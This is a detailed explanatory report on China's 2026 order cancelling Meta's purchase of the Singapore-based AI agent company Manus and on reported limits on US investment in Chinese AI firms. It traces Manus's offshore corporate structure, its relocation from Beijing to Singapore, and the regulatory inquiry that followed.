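# China's block of Meta's Manus acquisition and its approval requirement for US investment in technology companies

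## The companies, the regulators and the two decisions of April 2026

Two Chinese government decisions came to light in April 2026, three days apart, and both limit American ownership of AI companies with Chinese roots. On 24 April, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that regulators had told several private technology firms to refuse US capital unless the government approved it. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planner, prohibited the purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese founders, by Meta, the US owner of Facebook and Instagram. It also ordered the parties to undo the deal. The prohibition was published, but no Chinese agency has published the instructions on US capital, which are known only from press reports citing anonymous sources.

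Bloomberg's sources named three companies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. In the spring of 2026 it was trying to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models, was considering a $500 million share listing in Hong Kong. ByteDance, also based in Beijing, owns TikTok, runs one of China's most popular chatbots and is the country's most valuable start-up. According to Bloomberg, Moonshot and StepFun had received the guidance, but regulators had only "decided on" similar limits for ByteDance. Reuters missed this distinction in its first summary, which it then corrected.

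The NDRC did not respond to Bloomberg's questions before publication. It answered publicly on 22 May, when its spokesperson Li Chao told reporters that China had never required its technology companies to turn down foreign investment, according to Reuters' *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and must not harm national security. Li's statement denied a general ban on foreign money, but it is compatible with the narrower requirement Bloomberg had described, that companies get approval before taking American money.

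The public order against Meta's purchase of Manus is one sentence long. In the official English version, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the NDRC's review office prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. Chan, Leung and Chan noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) that the commission did not name Meta or give reasons. Meta replied that the transaction had complied fully with the law. Manus's website already described the company as part of Meta, so the parties apparently had to reverse a completed purchase, which is much harder than dropping a pending one. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *The Manus Decision* (2026), called the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

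### What Manus does

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses AI models to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A user can ask it to code an app, research a market or prepare a quarterly budget, and it returns the finished work. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, released it to invited users in March 2025.

Butterfly Effect did not build the large AI models that Manus depends on. Its co-founder Ji Yichao explained the design soon after the launch, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open source technology*. The user communicates only with an executor agent, which cannot see the inner details of the planner and knowledge agents working behind it. Ji said this separation helps control how much text a model has to handle at once. At that time, Manus used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the US company Anthropic, and several versions of the Chinese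 company Alibaba's Qwen models, which the Manus team had trained further for its own purposes. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, described the agent as running on existing Western models, which is right about Claude but leaves out Qwen.

If a user asks for a comparison of five suppliers, the software splits the request into steps, such as finding the companies, collecting their prices, putting the figures in a spreadsheet and writing a summary. It then passes each step to a model suited to it. By December 2025 Manus was choosing among models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service. Amazon Web Services' *Manus selects AWS to power general purpose AI agent serving millions globally* (2025) lists language understanding, splitting up tasks, planning, and writing and debugging code among the uses for these models. When a step requires a computer, for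 instance to run a program, Manus starts a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that keeps the task separate from others. Each sandbox takes about 125 milliseconds to start, and three operations staff could manage tens of thousands of them. Those figures come from a press release advertising Amazon's own products, but the scale is plausible, since Manus reported that more than 80 million virtual computers had been created by mid-December 2025.

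The company marketed Manus as the world's first general AI agent. *From Mind to Machine* (2025), an overview from two months after the launch, shows modest differences between Manus and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All four could browse the web on their own and fill in forms, although Anthropic's needed some programming to connect it.

Manus was available only outside China because it relied on US models that their developers did not offer in China, TechNode reported in *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). The company, though started by Chinese engineers, therefore had almost no Chinese customers, and it had no large model of its own. It had the software layer between the user and the models, and the people who knew how to build it. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, a lawyer's analysis from the Beijing firm JunHe, Zhou (2026) attributes the business's value to its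 algorithms, system architecture and method of coordinating several models, and adds that the team reportedly developed these largely in China.

### What Meta bought

Meta lacked that layer. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, welcomed the Manus team as "world class at exploring the capability overhang of today's models", in a post that appears in Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025). A capability overhang is the gap between what models can already do and what existing products use them for. Meta also faced competition from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, which had all launched agents for consumers. *Meta strikes a deal to acquire Manus* presents the purchase as a quick way for Meta to compete with them using technology already tested on the market.

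On 17 December 2025 Manus announced annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, of more than $100 million. It said its total run rate, which adds usage charges and other income, was above $125 million, up from $90 million in August. The company employed 105 people in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Meta and Manus announced the deal on 29 December 2025. They had reached agreement in about ten days, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). The companies have never disclosed the price, and *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta, omits it too. Press estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion, or 16 to 24 times Manus's run rate. Even the lowest estimate is four times Manus's reported valuation of $500 million in the spring of 2025, when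 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. Manus confirmed the $75 million but not the valuation, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal study of the case.

| | What the companies stated | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Not disclosed | $2 billion to $3 billion |
| Revenue, December 2025 | Recurring revenue above $100 million; run rate above $125 million | |
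| Funding round, spring 2025 | $75 million, led by Benchmark | Valuation of about $500 million |
| Time taken to agree the deal | Not disclosed | About ten days |

Meta bought the whole company, whereas the buyers in some other recent AI deals had only licensed a start-up's technology and hired its staff, a contrast Neowin noted at the time. This mattered later because a full purchase gives the buyer control, and foreign control of a Chinese business in a sensitive sector triggers the duty to file for a security review.

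Fortune (2025) reported that, under the announced terms, Manus's roughly 100 employees would join Meta's AI organisation. Manus would keep operating from Singapore and selling subscriptions through its app and website, while Meta built the technology into its own products. Meta also gave assurances that no Chinese ownership interests would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China (Associated Press, *Meta claims 'no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI'*, 2025). The earlier shareholders had included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the Chinese venture firm HSG.

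These promises addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but Chinese critics objected to the sale precisely because it would leave a product that began in China with no Chinese owner. According to Bloomberg, many academics in China deplored the loss of a valuable asset to the United States and feared that other start-ups would follow.

### The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce

Two agencies share responsibility for foreign investment that may affect China's security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has the wider role, covering economic planning, industrial policy and oversight of strategic investment. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) regulates trade and foreign investment from day to day and handles export controls, including those on technology.

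The two agencies jointly lead the security review, which examines whether a foreign investment affects China's national security. According to Zhou, they head what Chinese rules call a "working mechanism", and an office inside the NDRC does the daily work. That office can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. It issued the order on Manus. The NDRC published no reasoning, so O'Melveny, another law firm, inferred the decision's main legal basis from which office issued it.

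MOFCOM was the first of the two agencies to comment on the Manus case. On 8 January 2026, it said it would work with other departments to assess the purchase against the rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment abroad, among others. By April, Bloomberg's sources were describing an inquiry led by the NDRC and involving several agencies, including MOFCOM. The NDRC's office then blocked the deal on security grounds. Neither agency has announced a finding under the rules MOFCOM listed.

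Because of this division of work, clearing the security review would not settle whether a buyer may take the technology out of the country, which is a separate question under export control law. Zhou warns that AI deals often raise several such questions at once.

The NDRC also gave the guidance to Moonshot, according to Bloomberg. In that case it apparently instructed particular firms about their fundraising without publishing a rule or issuing a formal decision on any one deal.

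### The offshore holding structure

Both decisions concern companies that foreigners can own without buying shares in a business registered in mainland China. Investors instead own the business operating in China through an offshore holding structure, which is a chain of companies, often in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong.

A simple version has three companies. Company A, in the Cayman Islands, belongs to the founders and their investors. It has no staff and does nothing except hold shares. Company A owns Company B, in Hong Kong, which owns Company C, in Beijing. Company C employs the engineers, rents the office and develops the product.

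Suppose a US venture fund invests $10 million by buying new shares in Company A. Company A passes the money to Company B, which invests it in Company C in Beijing, where it pays salaries. Some years later, Company A lists on a stock exchange outside mainland China or is bought by a larger company, and the fund sells its shares for dollars. Company B never sold its shares in Company C, so Company C's owner hasn't changed on paper, but whoever controls Company A controls Company C.

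Chinese start-ups used such chains for about two decades, mainly because the dollar funding was abroad. Bloomberg reported on 24 April that much of the venture money behind the country's technology sector came from American pension funds and university endowments. An offshore parent gave those investors shares that they could later sell on a foreign market. Bankers call a company a red chip if it is incorporated outside mainland China but has its business and assets mainly inside it, and Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* describes red chip structures as the traditional preference of foreign investors. Zhou adds that the chains also let founders work under looser rules on exports, data and investment while keeping their access to China's engineers, data and market.

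The arrangement also suited the Chinese government for as long as it wanted its companies to find foreign money and partners. Its weakness, for a regulator, is that selling Company A can give a foreign buyer control of the engineers and their work in Beijing through a contract between two foreign companies, without anyone in China having to sign.

Manus had companies of this kind in both China and Singapore. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology dates from April 2022, and Butterfly Effect Pte, the Singapore company that operates the agent, from about 2023. Press reports mention a Cayman parent company, which Chambers could not verify. Unlike Company A in the example, which leaves its engineers in Beijing, Manus had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore months before Meta made its offer.

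## How Manus moved from China to Singapore

The business behind Manus left China in two stages. In 2023 its founders set up companies in Singapore and Hong Kong, while the engineers kept working in Beijing and Wuhan. In mid-2025 the founders and about 40 core staff moved to Singapore, and most of the other employees in China lost their jobs. The move was still incomplete when Meta announced its purchase, because a Chinese company and a Chinese website remained active.

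### A start-up in Beijing and Wuhan

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had previously run Nightingale Technology, a Wuhan software company that made tools for the messaging platform WeChat. In April 2022 he founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. TechNode's *Meta acquires Chinese AI startup Manus for billions in third largest deal* (2025) gives Wuhan as the company's birthplace. The Wuhan branch opened in 2022 and once had more than 50 people, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026).

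The company's first product was Monica, a browser extension that uses AI to summarise videos and documents. Yicai Global's *The AI agent concept plate is up and down!* (2025) described it as focused on overseas markets, so the business was looking for foreign customers well before its staff left China.

Manus's early funding came from Chinese investors. In an interview summarised in ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time*, Xiao said the first two funding rounds raised more than $10 million in total. The venture firm ZhenFund supplied the first round, reinvesting everything it had earned from Xiao's previous company. It joined the second with Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. In early 2024 ByteDance reportedly offered $30 million for the team, and Xiao refused. The lowest press estimate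 of Meta's price is $2 billion, more than 60 times ByteDance's offer.

### The companies of 2023

The founders then built the offshore structure. Its companies have confusingly similar names.

| Company | Registered in | Owners | Part in the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | Beijing, April 2022 | Xiao (28% in early 2025) and others | Monica; reportedly early work on Manus |
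| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | Beijing, July 2023 | Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) | AI software |
| Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) | Hong Kong, 2023 | A Cayman company | Holding company |
| Butterfly Effect Pte | Singapore, August 2023 | Butterfly Effect Holding | Operates Manus |
| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands, date not reported | Founders and investors | Holding company |

The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a deal that goes to the heart of the US-China AI rivalry* (2026) used corporate records to trace the Singapore company to its Cayman parent, Butterfly Effect Holding, whose name Chambers could not verify. Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025), which draws on the Chinese company-records service iQicha, mentions the Hong Kong branch. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), by three lawyers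 at the Chinese firm JT&N, places a Cayman company above the Hong Kong one and a Wuhan subsidiary below Red Butterfly. It does not name the Cayman company, which is presumably Butterfly Effect Holding.

If so, whoever bought the Cayman company would also get Red Butterfly. But Xiao personally held 28% of Beijing Butterfly Effect in early 2025, according to Chambers. Selling the Cayman company would not have changed Beijing Butterfly Effect's ownership unless contracts tied it to the rest of the group.

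At this stage the top of the ownership chain was abroad, but the offices, the engineers and the work on the product stayed in China. The Wire China took the 2023 registrations as a sign that the founders were already planning to relocate. That may be right, but the registrations are weak evidence for it, since Chinese start-ups commonly used offshore parents to raise dollars without needing to move. The Singapore company took over running the business in mid-2025, when it was nearly two years old. UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, wrongly dates the Cayman and Singapore structure itself to mid-2025.

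### Which company launched Manus?

When Manus came out in March 2025, most of the people who had built it worked in China. Sources disagree on which company employed them. Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) names Beijing Butterfly Effect as the company that launched the product, and the Wall Street Journal, which Chambers relies on, reported that Beijing Butterfly Effect's engineers developed the early version. The JT&N lawyers name Red Butterfly instead. Manus's privacy policy has presented it as a product of the Singapore company since the launch, and Google's app store lists that company as the developer.

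The Singapore company's role fits either account, because one company can publish software that another company's engineers wrote. Choosing between the two Beijing companies is harder, and the registry data conflict. Yicai Global, citing another records service, Tianyancha, reported that Xiao founded Red Butterfly in 2022, that the company launched Monica, and that Xiao gave up his shares in March 2023. But iQicha dates Red Butterfly's founding to July 2023, four months after Xiao reportedly gave up the shares.

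The 2022 founding and the link to Monica both fit Beijing Butterfly Effect, so Yicai may have confused the two companies. That would not explain the March 2023 exit, because Xiao held more than a quarter of the older company two years later. Registry entries list a company's owners and officers, not who wrote a piece of software. Employment contracts or copyright filings might show who wrote Manus, but none of the published accounts cites any. The evidence supports only the conclusion that engineers working for one or both Beijing companies developed Manus and that the Singapore company offered it to the public.

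### Benchmark's investment and the founders' departure

Benchmark led a $75 million round in April 2025, several times the total the company had raised before, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. At the reported valuation of $500 million, the whole round would have bought about 15% of the company, so most of the shares must have stayed with the founders and the earlier, mainly Chinese, investors.

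The Chinese AI video start-up HeyGen had also moved abroad, from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, but it asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American backers, according to TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*. Manus kept its Chinese shareholders when it moved its people. The Associated Press reported that Meta promised in December that no Chinese ownership would continue after the purchase, which implies that some of those shareholders remained until then.

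In May the owners doubled the registered capital of Red Butterfly, part of the Chinese side of the group, from $10 million to $20 million. Xiao also replaced Feng Qionghua as its legal representative, the person who can sign for a Chinese company. The capital increase suggests that the founders still had a use for a company in China a few weeks after the round. It does not prove that any of Benchmark's money reached Beijing, because registered capital is the sum that owners undertake to pay in.

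That same month the three founders, Xiao, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, moved to Singapore, according to the technology publication The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. Company records are consistent with this. In June the Singapore company moved its registered address from a secretarial firm to a WeWork shared office, and its updated filings listed a home address in the city for Xiao and an identification number of the kind given to long-term visa holders. Zhang announced the move at a conference in Singapore on 18 June, saying that the headquarters was now there, with further offices in Tokyo and California, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*.

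Manus was still considering more investment. In May it denied a report that it was seeking $100 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. By the end of the year, before Meta made its offer, it was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of $2 billion.

### The staff

The job cuts became known on 8 July. Manus had about 120 employees in China and had moved more than 40 core technical staff to Singapore, TMTPost reported. Manus offered the others severance of between "N+3" and "2N", where N is one month's pay for each year of service. Someone who had worked there for two years would have received four or five months' pay. In Singapore, the company was advertising for AI engineers and data scientists at S$8,000 to S$16,000 a month.

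Most later accounts count the 40 as part of the 120, which would mean that about 80 people were left behind. TMTPost's wording could also mean that the 120 were those still in China after the transfer. Yan (2026) writes in *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* that the China team shrank from 120 to 40, which implies that the 40 stayed in China. That is probably a misreading, because the earliest report places the 40 in Singapore.

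Manus gave no figures. It told the Chinese outlet The Paper only that it had adjusted some teams to work more efficiently, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025).

Reports also differ on how complete the closure was. The Information wrote that the company had shut down its entire China team. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* cites a report in The Paper that it had closed most of its Chinese operations. A laid-off employee expected no offices or business teams to remain, and in August the Financial Times found the Chinese offices empty. In December the company counted 105 employees, none of them based in China. If all of the roughly 40 relocated staff were still with the company, about 60 of the 105 were either new hires or had worked outside China before the move.

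### The technology

Much less is known about how the technology left. The JT&N lawyers say that a Beijing company still held the core business in June 2025, when the group decided to move its headquarters. They say the group then transferred its key staff and technology abroad in steps, leaving only less important business in China. The lawyers wrote this after the April 2026 order to explain why a security review could cover the deal. They rely on public information, give no dates for the transfers and cite no contracts.

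A Chinese company can move software abroad by signing over or licensing its rights to a foreign affiliate. Its engineers can also copy the code to servers abroad, or move abroad and write a new version from what they know. Cui Fan, a professor who advises the Ministry of Commerce, argued in January 2026 that regulators should ask which technologies the Chinese companies had passed to parties abroad, and when and how. Yan mentions allegations that Manus moved intellectual property to Singapore without the proper approvals. No Chinese agency has published a finding on these allegations, and Manus has not published the terms of any transfer.

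### The mainland users and the Chinese version

Manus had few mainland users to lose, although for a time it had planned to attract some. Days after the launch, Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with Alibaba's Qwen team to rebuild Manus's functions on Qwen's open models for a Chinese version.

In early July the website still listed the Chinese version as "under development". On 23 July Caixin Global wrote that there had been no further news of the partnership, and other press reports described the plan as shelved. Around the same time the company cleared its account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and blocked visitors with mainland internet addresses. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) treats the block as part of a deliberate effort to stop being a Chinese company. The block went further than declining to sell in China, because it shut out people who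 had been able to reach the site.

### Why the founders left

The motive Manus itself acknowledged was access to American models. It presented leaving China as part of becoming an international business that could avoid foreign blockades and use models such as Claude, according to the Internet Governance Project. Manus ran mainly on Claude, and Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese companies wherever they are located. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told The Wire China that the core product "would have disappeared" if Manus had remained Chinese. However, Anthropic extended its ban to majority-Chinese-owned companies abroad only in September 2025, after Manus had moved its headquarters, so that rule may have reinforced the founders' decision but cannot have prompted it.

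The worries of American investors probably had more influence on the timing. In May 2025, when the founders reportedly left, news broke that the US Treasury was examining whether Benchmark's investment complied with American limits on funding Chinese AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that this scrutiny led Manus to relocate, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cui also thought that US investment rules had "undoubtedly" driven Manus's step-by-step withdrawal from China, and admitted not expecting them to be so effective. The founders have not publicly confirmed this. But unlike access to models, it explains why they emptied their Chinese offices only in the months after they took American money, even though they had a Singapore company in place since 2023.

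Foreign customers were also a factor. Xiao said in a podcast that overseas users might be willing to pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and in dollars. According to The Decoder, the United States was the company's main target, and customers there increasingly saw Chinese connections as a risk. This concern is especially strong for an agent because users give it their documents and let it act for them.

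The same concern reportedly led the founders to decline investment offers from several Chinese local governments in early 2025, because government ties could bring scrutiny in Western markets. When a rumour spread in May that Wuhan might invest, Xiao quickly denied it. Manus also turned down meeting requests from Chinese authorities, according to The Wire China.

A source close to the company told TMTPost that a shortage of advanced Nvidia chips had slowed the product's development, but this is a less convincing motive for the move. Chips are a severe constraint for companies that train large models from scratch, which Manus did not do, and losing access to Claude would have hurt it far more.

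### What was still in China

A Chinese company that dismisses its staff and empties its offices still exists until its owners formally deregister it, a distinction that some accounts of the move do not make clear. In January 2026, The Wire China checked data from the records service WireScreen, which still listed Xiao as the legal representative and second-largest shareholder of Beijing Butterfly Effect. The company's Chinese version of Monica, at Monica.cn, was still running. All the founders were still Chinese citizens, according to Singapore registry documents.

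A Meta spokesperson said that Monica.cn would be wound down, but gave no date. It was still unclear whether Meta had acquired Beijing Butterfly Effect as part of the deal.

The original company therefore still existed at least half a year after the move to Singapore, but what happened to it later is uncertain. On 30 November 2026 Xiao set up another Beijing software company, 北京蝴蝶新生科技 (roughly "Butterfly Rebirth"), as sole owner, with registered capital of only 1,000 yuan, according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026). The new company could easily be confused with the 2022 one, but it is a separate legal entity, and its registration does not show whether the older company still exists.

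## From the first inquiry to the order cancelling the deal

Chinese regulators had noticed Manus's departure well before Meta made its offer. When the company began moving staff to Singapore in July 2025, officials privately raised concerns about tax and about data leaving the country, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *China Expands Review of Meta's $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026). They opened no formal inquiry because they expected the company to keep strong links with China, an expectation that the sale to Meta upset. Ten days after Meta and Manus announced the sale, the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said publicly that it would investigate.

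### The commerce ministry's statement of 8 January

MOFCOM made the statement at a regular briefing on 8 January 2026, in answer to a question from the South China Morning Post about reports that the ministry was already checking the deal for breaches of export control rules. The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, said that companies must obey Chinese law and complete the required procedures when they invest overseas, export technology, transfer data across borders, or carry out cross-border mergers and acquisitions. He Yadong then said that MOFCOM and other departments would assess whether this acquisition complied with the laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment.

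Xinhua's official report *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) and the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* agree on this wording. Chambers counts five areas of law under assessment, apparently by adding data transfers and cross-border mergers from the first list to the three in the second. But MOFCOM only reminded companies in general of their duties in those two areas. It did not say it was investigating whether Manus had broken the data rules.

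The three areas MOFCOM named all concern things leaving China. Officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell the business to Meta, according to a Financial Times report that Geopolitechs cites. The overseas investment rules would matter if one of the Beijing companies had put money, shares or intellectual property into the Singapore company.

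MOFCOM did not mention the security review that the NDRC used to block the deal in April, but regulators may have been considering it. *China Reviews Meta's $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported the same day that, according to Bloomberg's sources, regulators were also looking at possible national security implications.

Geopolitechs read the statement as a careful attempt to keep technology in China without frightening the country's technology companies. It expected MOFCOM to lead the investigation and thought China might not penalise Manus, which appeared to have left the country completely, but neither prediction came true.

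### How the NDRC came to lead

By 25 January, officials had widened the inquiry to include cross-border currency flows and tax reporting, PYMNTS reported, citing Bloomberg's sources. The sources also described overseas investment as an addition, but it had been on MOFCOM's list from the start. The review could still end without penalties, with changes to the deal or, in an extreme case, with an attempt to reverse it. Some officials had privately expressed support for Manus after the sale.

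The Financial Times later reported a much more hostile reaction at the top of the government. Shortly after the deal was announced in December, the National Security Commission, a Communist Party body led by President Xi Jinping, judged it a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. OODA Loop's *Inside China's probe of Meta's 'conspiratorial' $2bn Manus deal*, which summarises the report, attributes this to two people who learned of the assessment afterwards. Senior party leaders usually read the commission's reports themselves. The commission's assessment prompted a review by several agencies, including the NDRC, MOFCOM and the antitrust regulator. The agencies drew on export control, investment and competition law, according to The Decoder's *Beijing brands Meta's Manus acquisition as "conspiratorial"*.

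If this account is right, senior leaders had already decided that the sale was harmful when MOFCOM issued its mild statement of 8 January, and the agencies spent the next months working out what they could legally do about it. The consultancy Trivium China describes the period in much the same way in *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026). But the account comes from two anonymous people with second-hand knowledge. It also does not mean that everyone in government agreed on the remedy, since some officials worried that aggressive measures would alarm the technology sector.

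No agency has explained when or why the NDRC took the lead. The most likely reason is the choice of law. To use the export rules, MOFCOM would probably have had to show that Manus's technology was on China's control list, and no published evidence shows that it was. The security review, which the NDRC's office conducts, uses a broader test of whether an investment affects national security. MOFCOM jointly leads that review, so it still had a part in the decision the NDRC announced.

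### The questioning of Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao

The NDRC's role became visible in March. According to TBPN Digest's *China cracks down on executives linked to Meta's $2B Manus acquisition* (2026), a news summary dated 17 March, NDRC officials had called in executives of Meta and Manus late in the previous week to express concern about the deal, and had apparently restricted the Manus executives from returning to Singapore. The summary credits the New York Times with the first report of the summons.

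On 25 March the Financial Times identified two of them as Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist. Three people told the newspaper that the NDRC had questioned the pair in Beijing about possible violations of foreign investment rules involving Manus's companies in mainland China, according to OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta*. Two of the three said officials then told the founders that they could travel freely within China but could not leave during the review. The reports do not mention Zhang Tao, the third founder. Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country*.

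In January, MOFCOM had asked what Manus took out of China. The NDRC was now asking about foreign ownership of the companies Manus still had there, which is the kind of question a security review covers. The NDRC had therefore probably settled on its legal route by mid-March, about six weeks before the order.

Accounts differ on how formal the travel restriction was. Most outlets followed the Financial Times in reporting that China had barred the founders from leaving. According to Chambers, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised the two men not to leave for the time being but had not imposed a formal exit ban, though its headline said that Manus's leaders "can't leave China".

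The two versions are closer than they look. Under a formal exit ban, border officers stop a person who tries to leave. The Financial Times's sources instead described an instruction that officials gave after a meeting, which can be guidance in law and still work as a ban. Xiao and Ji are Chinese citizens whose company was under investigation, so ignoring the NDRC would have been a serious risk for them. None of the accounts mentions a written order or an attempt to leave.

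When an Agence France-Presse reporter asked about the restriction on 26 March, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

Chambers attributes a similar reply to MOFCOM at its 2 April briefing, but two news agency reports of that briefing do not include one. In Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026), He Yadong says only that the government supports cross-border business and technological cooperation that follow Chinese law. Cash (2026), in *China says it supports law-abiding transnational deals*, gives the same answer for Reuters and notes that the question was about what measures China would take over the acquisition. Chambers may have confused the two ministries or used a fuller record of the briefing. In either case,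 a spokesperson's statement that they are "not aware" of a restriction is not a denial, and the NDRC, which held the meeting, has not confirmed the restriction.

The restriction lasted at least until the order. On 28 April, Wu, Chen and Baptista reported for Reuters, again citing unnamed sources, that Xiao and Ji were still barred from leaving. Whatever its legal form, the restriction kept the two people who ran Manus within reach of the Chinese authorities while their company was registered abroad and had an American owner.

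### The order of 27 April

Bloomberg's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) called the NDRC's one-sentence decision a surprise. Trivium China had expected an intervention since January, according to its *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*.

The NDRC's review office, formally the Office of the Working Mechanism for Security Review of Foreign Investment, issued the order in Chinese, and English versions differ on its scope. Crellin quotes a version that prohibits "foreign investment in Manus", which could rule out every foreign shareholder. Xinhua's official English version prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project", which covers only this deal. The narrower wording is more likely to be right, because Xinhua is the state news agency and the rest of the sentence is about cancelling one acquisition.

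Lawyers have also drawn conclusions from the word "project". Chambers translates the phrase as the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" and argues that the NDRC was reviewing the technology, the team and the whole move out of China, not only the shares of one Singapore company. This argument depends on the translation, because in Xinhua's English the "project" refers to the acquisition itself rather than to what Manus consists of. Chambers concedes that the published decision does not specify which companies, technology, data or staff it covers.

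The order leaves out most of what the parties, or anyone planning a similar deal, would want to know:

- **The buyer.** Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, added Meta's name when it restated the decision in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI* as a ban on "Meta's acquisition of Manus". Nobody disputes that this was the deal in question.
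- **The reasons.** The NDRC said that it had acted "in accordance with laws and regulations" but did not identify any of them or explain why Chinese rules applied to a company based in Singapore.
- **A deadline.** The published text gives no date by which the parties had to finish, so outsiders could not tell when they would be in breach.
- **The assets.** The parties had to cancel the deal, but the order does not say whether returning the shares would be enough or whether Meta also had to give up code, data and staff.

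The NDRC may have given the parties more detailed instructions in private. It has not published any.

Officials added little afterwards. Xinhua's *Chinese foreign ministry says decisions regarding foreign investment made in accordance with laws, regulations* (2026) reports that Lin Jian, when asked about the decision on 28 April, said that the government reviews foreign investment according to law. The state-backed newspaper Global Times gave more detail the same day. According to Wu and colleagues, it wrote that what mattered was how far Manus's technology, talent and data were connected to China, not where the company was registered, and that the biggest point of contention was that Manus had abruptly "cut ties" with China after taking American money. This is the closest to an official explanation, but a newspaper article does not bind the NDRC, and the reviewers may have had other grounds.

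Chambers also infers that a prohibition usually means talks have failed, because the review rules let a buyer explain itself, change its plans or accept conditions. Talks may have failed here, since the NDRC met executives of both companies in March, but no source reports that the NDRC offered Meta any conditions.

### Whether the purchase had already closed

Some accounts of the order describe the purchase as not yet completed. Chan and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press, called it "planned", and Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, and the lawyer Zhou called it "proposed". Reports were already unclear on this point when the deal was announced. On 30 December 2025, Bloomberg wrote that Meta had agreed to buy Manus, while the Associated Press wrote that Meta "is buying" it but also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the deal had closed.

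The evidence that the deal had closed is much stronger. Wu and colleagues reported that Meta completed the purchase in December and that all of Manus's earlier investors then left the company. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026) and the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) also date completion to late December. Bloomberg's sources had said by 25 January that the backers had been paid, which normally happens when a deal closes.

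The Decoder agrees that the purchase was complete but, unlike the other reports, says it closed "earlier this year", meaning in 2026. The companies have not published a closing date. December is better supported, but even on The Decoder's account the deal had probably closed by the time of the payouts, three months before the order.

Meta finished so quickly partly because it did not wait for Chinese approval. It spent only a few weeks checking Manus, and neither company asked Chinese regulators to approve the purchase or the earlier move to Singapore, five sources told Wu and colleagues. This angered senior Chinese officials and left the NDRC no chance to stop the deal before Meta paid.

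### Meta's response

Meta defended the purchase in almost the same words before and after the order. In March its spokesperson Andy Stone said the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that Meta expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", according to TBPN Digest. Stone added that the Manus team was "now deeply integrated into Meta". This is further evidence that the deal had closed, and it suggests that reversing it would be hard.

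Chan and colleagues reported that on 27 April Meta repeated its claim of full compliance and again said it anticipated an appropriate resolution to the inquiry. By then the NDRC had already issued its decision. Meta may have reused its earlier statement, or it may have hoped that the terms were still negotiable.

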